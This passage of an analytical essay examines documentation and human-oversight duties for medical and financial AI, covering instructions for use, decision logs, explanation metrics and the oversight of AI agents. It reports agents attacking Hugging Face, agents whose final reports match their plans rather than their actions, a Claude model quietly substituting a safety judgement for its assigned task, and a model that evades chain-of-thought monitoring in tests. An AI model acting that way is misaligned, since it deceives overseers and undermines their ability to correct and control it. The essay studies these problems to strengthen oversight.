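For AI devices, the FDA can approve a "predetermined change control plan", in which the manufacturer sets out in advance which changes it will make and how it will check them. Such a plan was reported for only 16.7 per cent of the devices authorised in 2024. The other manufacturers may plan no changes or apply for approval of each one, so the figure doesn't show how many documents are out of date. But it suggests that few hospitals can learn from the public summaries what will change after they buy a device.

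The AI Act similarly requires the instructions for use to cover changes planned in advance. But the operator can apply those instructions only if it knows which version it is running. Showing the version number on the screen, with a link to the matching instructions, would be a more reliable way to inform the operator than emailing the purchasing department.

### Finding the information and acting on it

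In *Transparency in healthcare AI*, Spagnolli, Tolomini and colleagues (2026) tested whether people would know where to look in the instructions for use. They condensed the contents required by Article 13 into 12 headings and showed them to 812 managers, health professionals, patients and IT workers in Europe. Each participant got two of 24 questions about a medical AI device and chose the heading where they would expect to find each answer. Random guessing would have put about 8 per cent of the choices under each heading.

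On whether a person oversees the device, 71 per cent chose the same heading. On whether there are patients for whom the device is not recommended, the most popular heading got only 44 per cent, although a radiologist who wants to know about patients after surgery would need exactly this answer. For 15 of the 24 questions, no heading attracted more than half of the participants. (Spagnolli and colleagues count 16, but their table gives 15.)

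Some questions, such as whether insurers cover the treatment, have no obvious place under Article 13, so disagreement about them is unsurprising. Participants also saw only headings, whereas the reader of a real document could search the text. But agreement doesn't mean that people chose the right heading, and an overseer's actual task is harder than the survey because it involves understanding a passage and applying it to a case.

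Managers and health professionals also had different priorities. Health professionals ranked the availability of training seventh among the 24 questions, while managers ranked it twenty-first. Each question got only about ten ratings from health professionals, so the exact ranks mean little, but a hospital would still be wise to let radiologists read the instructions before a manager signs the contract.

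Documentation might affect which system people choose. In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, one of the researchers, a Hugging Face employee, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. In one batch of 16 models, weekly downloads rose by 29 per cent, while those of comparable models didn't change significantly. In the other batch of 26, downloads rose by about 2 per cent, the same as in the comparison group. The effect is therefore uncertain, and it isn't possible to tell from downloads whether people chose a more suitable model or just a better-presented one.

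After the purchase, a hospital can check its AI against the vendor's figures, but many hospitals don't. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* summarises several surveys. In one, 47.4 per cent of hospitals had not assessed the accuracy of their AI. In another, 70.7 per cent of the hospitals that had adopted AI had assessed its accuracy, but only 56.9 per cent had looked for bias. The surveys don't show whether better documents would have led to more checks. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* lists a lack of training programmes and time alongside missing information from manufacturers, and a longer manual would make the shortage of time worse.

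The form of the document may help. In *Transparency of artificial intelligence/machine learning-enabled medical devices*, FDA staff acknowledge that much of the information on the agency's website is written by or for manufacturers, and suggest graphics and plain-language summaries for everyone else. *MetaGAI* (2026) cites earlier work in which interactive model cards helped users understand a model's behaviour better than static ones. With an interactive card, a radiologist could, for instance, select "after surgery" and see the error rate for those patients.

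### Reconstructing a decision from a log

A provider can document only the failures it knows about. With a log, the operator can discover others, though only after they have occurred.

To reconstruct a decision, an investigator needs at least the input, the model version, the output and what the human did with it. *Transforming medical device clinical trials with agentic AI* adds the sources of evidence, the system's uncertainty and a record of who authorised the decision. It warns that organisations may notice a missing entry only during an inspection, when it may be too late to reconstruct anything.

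Suppose a patient complains that the hospital transferred her to a specialist clinic because of a bleed that turned out not to exist. In this invented example, the safety team finds the following record:

| What the log contains | Entry | What the team can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Scan number and type of scanner | Find the scan and analyse it again |
| Version and settings | Version 2.4, flags scores above 0.50 | Find the instructions that applied |
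| Output | Score of 0.62, flag shown at 14:02:10 | Establish what the radiologist saw |
| Human action | Flag accepted at 14:02:14 | Establish who decided, and how quickly |

The team asks the vendor to run the scan through version 2.3, which the hospital used until the previous month. The score is 0.31, too low for a flag. The update therefore contributed to the false alarm, which the radiologist accepted within four seconds.

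The team then compares the last 10,000 scans before the update with the first 10,000 after it. Before the update, the tool flagged 1,000 scans and radiologists overrode 60 of the flags. After it, the tool flagged 1,500 and they overrode five. The increase in flags is a sign of drift, a change in the data or in the model's behaviour since the provider tested it. The team checks the log for new scanners or different patients to rule out other causes.

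The near-zero override rate could mean that the new version is almost always right, so the team has specialists review 200 randomly chosen flags. They find that 24 of them, or 12 per cent, are false, which suggests about 180 false flags among all 1,500. Even if all five overrides were correct, the radiologists caught no more than about 3 per cent of the false flags. The hospital can now go back to the old version and reduce the number of scans per shift.

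The investigation would have failed if the vendor had deleted version 2.3. It would also have failed if the patient had complained after eight months and the hospital had kept the log for only six months, as the AI Act generally requires. To address such problems, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) ask assessors in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* to check for logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, version control that can reproduce earlier states of the system, and rules on how long to keep records without storing more personal data than necessary.

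They class all of these as "controls", which an assessor checks by confirming that a procedure or record exists. The assessor could go further and ask the operator to reconstruct ten past decisions picked at random.

### The TRACE proposal

The hospital's log doesn't show whether anyone could have explained the tool's outputs. Pathak (2026), in *TRACE*, proposes to measure this continuously. He uses the term "explainability debt" for decisions that no available method can explain well enough, and calculates it as follows:

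1. Each week, the operator draws 500 decisions, 300 of them at random and 200 from a high-risk category.
2. It explains each decision with SHAP and LIME.
3. It gives each explanation a quality score between 0 and 1. Half of the score depends on how much of the prediction the most important features account for, 30 per cent on whether SHAP and LIME rank the features similarly, and 20 per cent on whether similar decisions had similar explanations the week before.
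4. The debt score is the share of decisions whose best explanation scores below 0.75.

The operator then fits a straight line to the weekly scores to predict when they will exceed a limit, which Pathak sets at 0.25. A separate daily check applies a stricter standard to high-risk decisions.

Pathak reports a year of results from one unnamed fraud-detection system. Its accuracy remained at 98.46 per cent while its debt score rose from 0.11 to 0.23. If correct, this would be a useful finding, because a bank that monitored only accuracy would not have noticed the change. But the figures contradict one another:

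- Pathak writes that the score exceeded the limit in week 52, as predicted. His table gives 0.23 for that week, which is below 0.25.
- He reports an increase of 0.008 per week. The values in the table rise by only about 0.0024 per week.
- He attributes 78 per cent of the debt to transactions above 10,000 dollars, which make up 12 per cent of the volume and have a debt score of 0.62. They would then contribute 0.07 to the total of 0.23, or about a third.
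- He writes that nobody was measuring the quality of explanations before the auditors arrived, but also that he measured it from the day the system was launched.

Pathak has a provisional patent application for the method. He doesn't name the system his data come from, so nobody else can check them. He also assumes that Article 13 has applied since August 2026, but the Omnibus postponed it. His assumption that the article requires an explanation of each decision is doubtful.

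Other parts of TRACE remain proposals. Experts were to judge each month whether the explanations were acceptable, but Pathak gives no results. The case study used only the simplest of four remedies, a restriction on the system. The debt score then dipped by 0.01 before rising again. It is therefore unknown whether a lower score means people understand the system better. SHAP and LIME can produce explanations that agree but still mislead a credit officer about what would happen if the applicant's savings disappeared.

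The underlying idea doesn't depend on these figures. An operator could sample decisions regularly, report high-risk ones separately, and test whether staff who see the explanations override more wrong outputs than right ones. This would cost more than an automatic score, but it would measure whether the explanations help overseers.

### What documentation costs

Liang and colleagues' 42 new model cards averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes each to write, or 28 hours in total. This is only the writing time for an employee with a background in AI research. It doesn't include testing a model, having lawyers review the text or updating it, so it can't serve as an estimate for the technical documentation that the AI Act requires.

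Software can reduce the work of writing documentation. *MetaGAI* provides a benchmark for programs that generate model cards and data cards automatically. In Liang and colleagues' sample, tools for building models had already produced about 85 per cent of the sections on environmental impact. Automation works well for carbon emissions, which a program can estimate while it trains the model, but someone has to look for a model's failures before they can be described.

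The benefits depend mainly on how many people act on the information. Suppose the CT vendor spends 200 hours finding and describing the tool's weakness after surgery, and 20 hospitals each read 20,000 scans a year. As in the earlier example, 50 of every 1,000 scans are of patients who have had surgery, and the tool is wrong on 20 of those 50. With a warning on the screen, radiologists correct ten of these errors but wrongly change three correct outputs. That makes seven fewer errors per 1,000 scans, or 2,800 a year, so the vendor's work comes to about four minutes for each error avoided in a year. If the warning is only in the manual and one radiologist in 50 remembers it, radiologists avoid 56 errors a year, and the vendor's work comes to more than three and a half hours for each.

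The hospitals have more work to do than the vendor. If radiologists spend five extra minutes on each of the 20,000 scans with a warning, this adds up to almost 1,700 hours a year, or about 36 minutes per error avoided. That may be a good use of their time, but the hospitals have to allow for it in their targets for scans per shift.

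## Whether the duties work for AI agents

The CT tool produces one output per scan, and nothing happens to the patient until a person acts on it. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that plans a task and carries it out step by step using tools such as databases, email or payment systems. Suppose a bank lets an agent handle small loans from start to finish. The agent collects the applicant's documents, enters her income, runs the credit model, emails her a contract and pays out the loan once she signs. The AI Act's articles on logs, instructions and oversight have no separate rules for agents, and the American bank regulators left agents out of their 2026 guidance.

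Agents are harder to oversee for several reasons. An early mistake affects everything that follows, so if the agent enters the wrong income, the credit score, the contract and the payment will all be wrong. Small error rates also add up. If an agent gets each of 40 independent steps right 99 per cent of the time, it completes only about 67 per cent of its tasks without a mistake. Agents also work faster than anyone can read, and some of their actions have lasting effects. A credit officer can easily override a score, but once the money has left the bank she has to ask for it back. If the agent calls her in at step 31, she first has to find out what happened in the previous 30.

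*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examines an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The incident is an extreme example of scale, as the agents sent one another over 70,000 messages and files within about five days. At ten seconds each, a person would need more than eight days without a break to read them. Three investigators used the records to reconstruct much of what had happened, but they had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, and a small part of the activity was missing from their data. Their report came out in late August, too late to affect the July incident, though it may help prevent another.

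There are three main ways to keep an overseer informed and able to steer an agent.

| Method | What the overseer sees | What she can still change | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | The next action, such as "pay 8,000 euros to this account" | That action, before it takes effect | She gets too many requests and stops reading them, or each step looks harmless by itself |
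| Readable plan with fixed limits | The intended steps, and what the agent may never do | The whole task before it starts; the limits apply throughout | The agent departs from the plan, or causes a harm for which nobody set a limit |
| Logs with alerts | Unusual actions, during or after the event | The remaining steps, and any effects that are reversible | The alert comes too late, or the harmful action doesn't trigger one |

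### Approval before each action

Approval seems to give the overseer the most control, because the agent can't act without her, but the number of requests is a problem. Most research on this concerns coding agents, which write and run software for developers. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, analysed records of real sessions with such agents. The 5,475 sessions in which the agent acted contained 355,942 actions, an average of 65 each. If every action needed approval, a developer with ten sessions a day would have to approve about 650 actions.

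Many developers approve at least some of an AI agent's actions without looking closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Their most common safeguard, used by 63 per cent, was requiring approval or a warning before risky actions, but 64 per cent often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share was almost as high (61 per cent) among those who carefully checked the agent's code. Developers can still inspect the code afterwards, but it may show no trace of an action such as deleting a file.

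Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Among developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70 per cent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who hadn't. The difference persisted when Wu and colleagues accounted for how much people used agents. This is a problem for documentation duties, since instructions for use are supposed to make overseers more careful by telling them about risks. But a single survey can't establish cause and effect, the answers are self-reported, and approving a routine action without close review can be sensible.

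Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, were less likely to approve four sensitive types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. This fits the earlier evidence that information helps most when it makes checking faster.

Approval also directs attention to single actions, while the mistake may lie in the task as a whole. When asked why they intervened, 65 per cent of developers said that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while only 34 per cent mentioned a risky command. A request to email a contract looks harmless even if the loan amount in it is based on the wrong income.

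### How oversight can wear people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents makes people worse at it. Margaret Mitchell had also led the proposal for model cards, so the criticism doesn't come from an opponent of documentation. The argument runs as follows:

1. Nobody can test every sequence of actions in advance, so people have to assess an agent while it works.
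2. These people are usually also the users. They pursue their own task, follow a stream of plans and actions, and approve requests until they stop paying attention, which is known as approval fatigue.
3. Because the agent does the work, they lose practice in the skills they would need to judge it.
4. If the provider treats approvals as a sign of success when it trains the next model, a tired person's approvals reward confident summaries that are easy to accept.

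The second step has the most direct support, including Wu and colleagues' survey. The evidence for the third comes largely from research into other kinds of automation and from people's own accounts of losing focus. The fourth is possible but has not been shown to happen.

Mitchell and colleagues also argue that better explanations and logs are necessary but would not solve the problem, because people need attention and judgement to use them, and explanations can increase misplaced trust. They recommend changes to the overseer's work, such as breaks, rotation between tasks, and an end to productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. The agent could also finish a logical unit of work and submit it as a batch, so that the overseer can judge related actions together.

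They also propose planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the overseer catches them. They acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse to judge overseers' performance.

### A readable plan with fixed limits

A plan is short, and the overseer can change any part of it before the agent starts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that the developers did much of their oversight before the agent started and rarely watched it work. The developers wrote standing instructions, discussed the design with the agent and divided large tasks into small ones that they could test separately.

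This is consistent with Sheridan's view that supervisors also plan and teach. However, several developers then treated the plan as a reliable account of what the agent had done. One looked at the plan and the result and said, "I don't care what it does in between." The interviews took place in summer 2025, mostly at one company, and concerned fairly small tasks. People may watch more closely when more is at stake.

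Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested whether the plan deserves this trust. They compared an agent's plan, the log of its actions, and its final report to the user. They reduced each to a sequence of action types and calculated what share of the report's sequence also appeared, in the same order, in the plan and in the log:

repair index = share of the report found in the plan − share of the report found in the log

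Suppose the bank's agent plans to fetch the payslips, enter the income and compare it with the tax record. It skips the comparison but reports doing all three steps. The whole report appears in the plan and two thirds of it in the log, so the index is 1 − 2/3, or one third. A positive value means the report resembles the plan more than what happened.

Reports leaned more towards the plan as the agent departed further from it, which is when the overseer most needs an independent account, though they did not lean towards it in general. It is unclear how often the reports were false. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a language model judge whether the log supported individual claims, but the model's answers matched a human reader's on only 55 of 99 claims, so they drew no conclusions from its judgments.

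Fixed limits are more dependable than a plan if software enforces them. An agent without access to payments above 5,000 euros can't make one, even if its plan includes one and nobody is watching. One developer in the interviews kept a list of things the agent must never delete, while others used the default settings. In Wu and colleagues' survey, differences between developers explained 28 per cent of the variation in how much freedom they gave their agents, while differences between types of work explained only 2 per cent. A bank should therefore set the limits centrally so that they don't depend on who is on duty.

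Limits on an agent's actions fail when nobody foresaw the harm, or when permitted actions combine to cause it. An agent limited to 5,000 euros per payment can still make 20 such payments. It is also hard to correct an agent if its plan turns out to be wrong halfway through. Some of the developers interviewed said that redirecting an agent was unreliable, and one had to stop it and start again. A developer can usually discard faulty code before restarting, but if the bank has already sent an applicant a contract, a second one will confuse them.

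### Logs with alerts

A log has the advantage that the software around the agent records each action, whereas the agent itself writes the summary that people usually read. In the coding sessions, a summary referred to about one action in eleven, and a reader with only the summary could recover roughly a fifth of the log. These shares were about the same whether or not someone later had to correct the work, so a developer couldn't tell from a summary's coverage which sessions needed checking.

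The one-in-eleven figure makes the summaries look worse than they are. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched each claim to at most one action, so "I updated all 20 files" counts as reporting only one action. A good summary should also leave out most routine steps. Still, an operator would be wise to base alerts on the log rather than on the agent's own account. Few seem able to do so, as only 20 per cent of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited their agents' actions.

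People can read an agent's record and still miss the errors in it. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports on three studies of an agent that operates a computer. Participants who saw a detailed list of the agent's steps missed small but important errors. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but didn't meaningfully improve their accuracy. In preliminary research with 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that people often didn't notice their own lapses in oversight.

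Alerts reduce how much people have to read, but they need to pause the agent as well as notify someone. If the bank's agent acts every three seconds and the officer takes two minutes to open an alert, the agent will have taken 40 more actions by then. BaFin's stopping rule works on the same principle. Too many pauses would bring back constant approval, which people don't want. In a survey of 21 experienced users described in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred the agent to check in at important milestones, and two preferred it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

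The three methods can therefore complement one another. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends deciding explicitly which form of oversight applies to payments, deletions, permission changes and messages to outsiders. The bank could let its agent read files freely but log what it reads, pause the agent when an income looks implausible, and require approval for the payment.

### The chain of thought as an explanation

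Many language models write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This looks like an ideal output explanation because it is in plain language, accompanies individual decisions and requires no separate program such as SHAP. The bank's agent might write: "The form gives a monthly income of 38,400 euros, but the payslip shows 3,200. The form probably gives the annual figure, so I will use 3,200." The officer can check this against the payslip.

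Like any other explanation, a model's written reasoning is faithful only if the reasons it gives are the ones that led to the action. One way to test this is to slip a hint at the answer into a question. If the model changes its answer because of the hint but doesn't mention it, the written reasoning has left out the deciding factor. According to the overview in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), models often do this, and they sometimes keep writing out reasoning long after settling on an answer. The reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. This is encouraging for long and difficult tasks, but reasoning about the simple decisions within them may be less faithful.

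*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be more consistent, describes a test that an operator could use. The operator changes the factor that the chain of thought named as decisive and checks whether the model's behaviour changes accordingly. The bank could rerun the application with a payslip for 2,000 euros. If the agent still enters 3,200, the payslip can't have been the reason.

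How much a chain of thought reveals also depends on the model. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined cases in which models did not stay faithful to a source, as their task required. For a Claude model, 65 per cent of the chains of thought contained an argument that the source was misinformation. Such reasoning looks responsible, but a reader who hasn't seen the original instruction can't tell that the model has replaced its task with a safety assessment. For GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the chain of thought most often didn't mention the departure from the task.

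OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) stated that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which roughly means that an observer is less able to detect unwanted behaviour from what the model writes. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. OpenAI's model card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial", according to The Stack. OpenAI adds that the findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often overall. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought. According to Fortune (2026), some outside experts fear that other companies will go further and build models whose reasoning people can't read at all.

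A provider that offers the chain of thought as a tool for interpreting outputs would therefore have to test each new version and report the result. Operators can't yet rely on providers to do this. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI report some results, but their different methods make their models hard to compare.

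Until this improves, overseers should treat a chain of thought as a source of leads. An officer has good reason to step in if the agent writes that it is guessing an applicant's income, but if it writes that it has checked everything, she should still look for those checks in the log.

### Adding limits and points of no return

One response to these problems is to give the duties new content. Current documentation mainly describes how accurate a system is, while the operator of an agent also has to know what it is able to do. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, divide an agent's authority into four sets of rights. For the bank's agent, they might look like this:

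- Data: it may read the applicant's documents, but not other customers' accounts.
- Inferences: it may estimate her income, but not her state of health from card payments.
- Tools: it may use the credit model and email, but not change its own permissions.
- Actions: it may send contracts, but not release payments above 5,000 euros.

Another proposal is to keep a record that traces each decision from the source data to its effect in the world, with an entry whenever one agent hands over to another. An ordinary log of outputs might not show these handovers.

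The documents should also identify points of no return, the last moments at which someone can prevent an effect, much as BaFin suggests for critical processes. An overseer can intervene in time only if:

time until the alert + time to understand it + time to stop the agent < time until the effect is irreversible

Suppose the alert appears after one minute, the officer needs 20 minutes to get to it and understand it, and stopping the agent takes another minute. These 22 minutes always make her too late if the bank pays out immediately, however good the explanation, but she has ample time if it waits a day. Once the bank has written these figures down, it can see that it needs the delay.

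Irreversible actions may be rare enough for people to take each approval request seriously. In the coding sessions, 0.3 per cent of actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands. A developer who had to approve only these would get about one request every five sessions, instead of 65 per session. The pattern covered only commands such as recursive deletions and would miss, for example, sending a confidential email. Even so, choosing carefully what needs approval can greatly reduce the number of requests. Developers want similar controls. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make them give agents more freedom, 59 per cent of the responses called for limits, a view of what the agent was doing, or a way to undo it, and 66 per cent asked for reliability.

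### Keeping some processes out of agents' hands

The other response is that operators should not delegate some processes to agents at all. If an agent can cause serious and irreversible harm before anyone could react, a more detailed document only records that nobody was in control. Mitchell and colleagues come close to this view when they say that people rarely ask whether oversight of a given system is possible, but their proposals aim to support overseers better. Wu and colleagues suggest a narrower ban, under which agents would never be allowed to take certain actions.

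The need for speed alone is a poor reason to refuse to delegate a decision to an AI agent. A bank may have to block a stolen card within seconds, and no employee could do that for every transaction. A wrongly blocked card is a nuisance, but the bank can unblock it. The case against delegation is much stronger when the harm would be permanent and the decision can't wait. People also make mistakes, and keeping the work with them makes applicants wait longer.

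How well the duties work depends largely on whether the operator can separate the irreversible step from the rest. The bank's agent could prepare the loan and leave the payment to the officer. Limits and points of no return would then be enough if she can judge the file in the time she has. If she can judge it only by repeating the agent's work, her approval adds little, and the bank has in effect delegated the payment as well. The bank could test this by putting wrong incomes in some of the files before she sees them. If she approves most of those files, the bank has to give her more time or better evidence, or stop using the agent for these loans.
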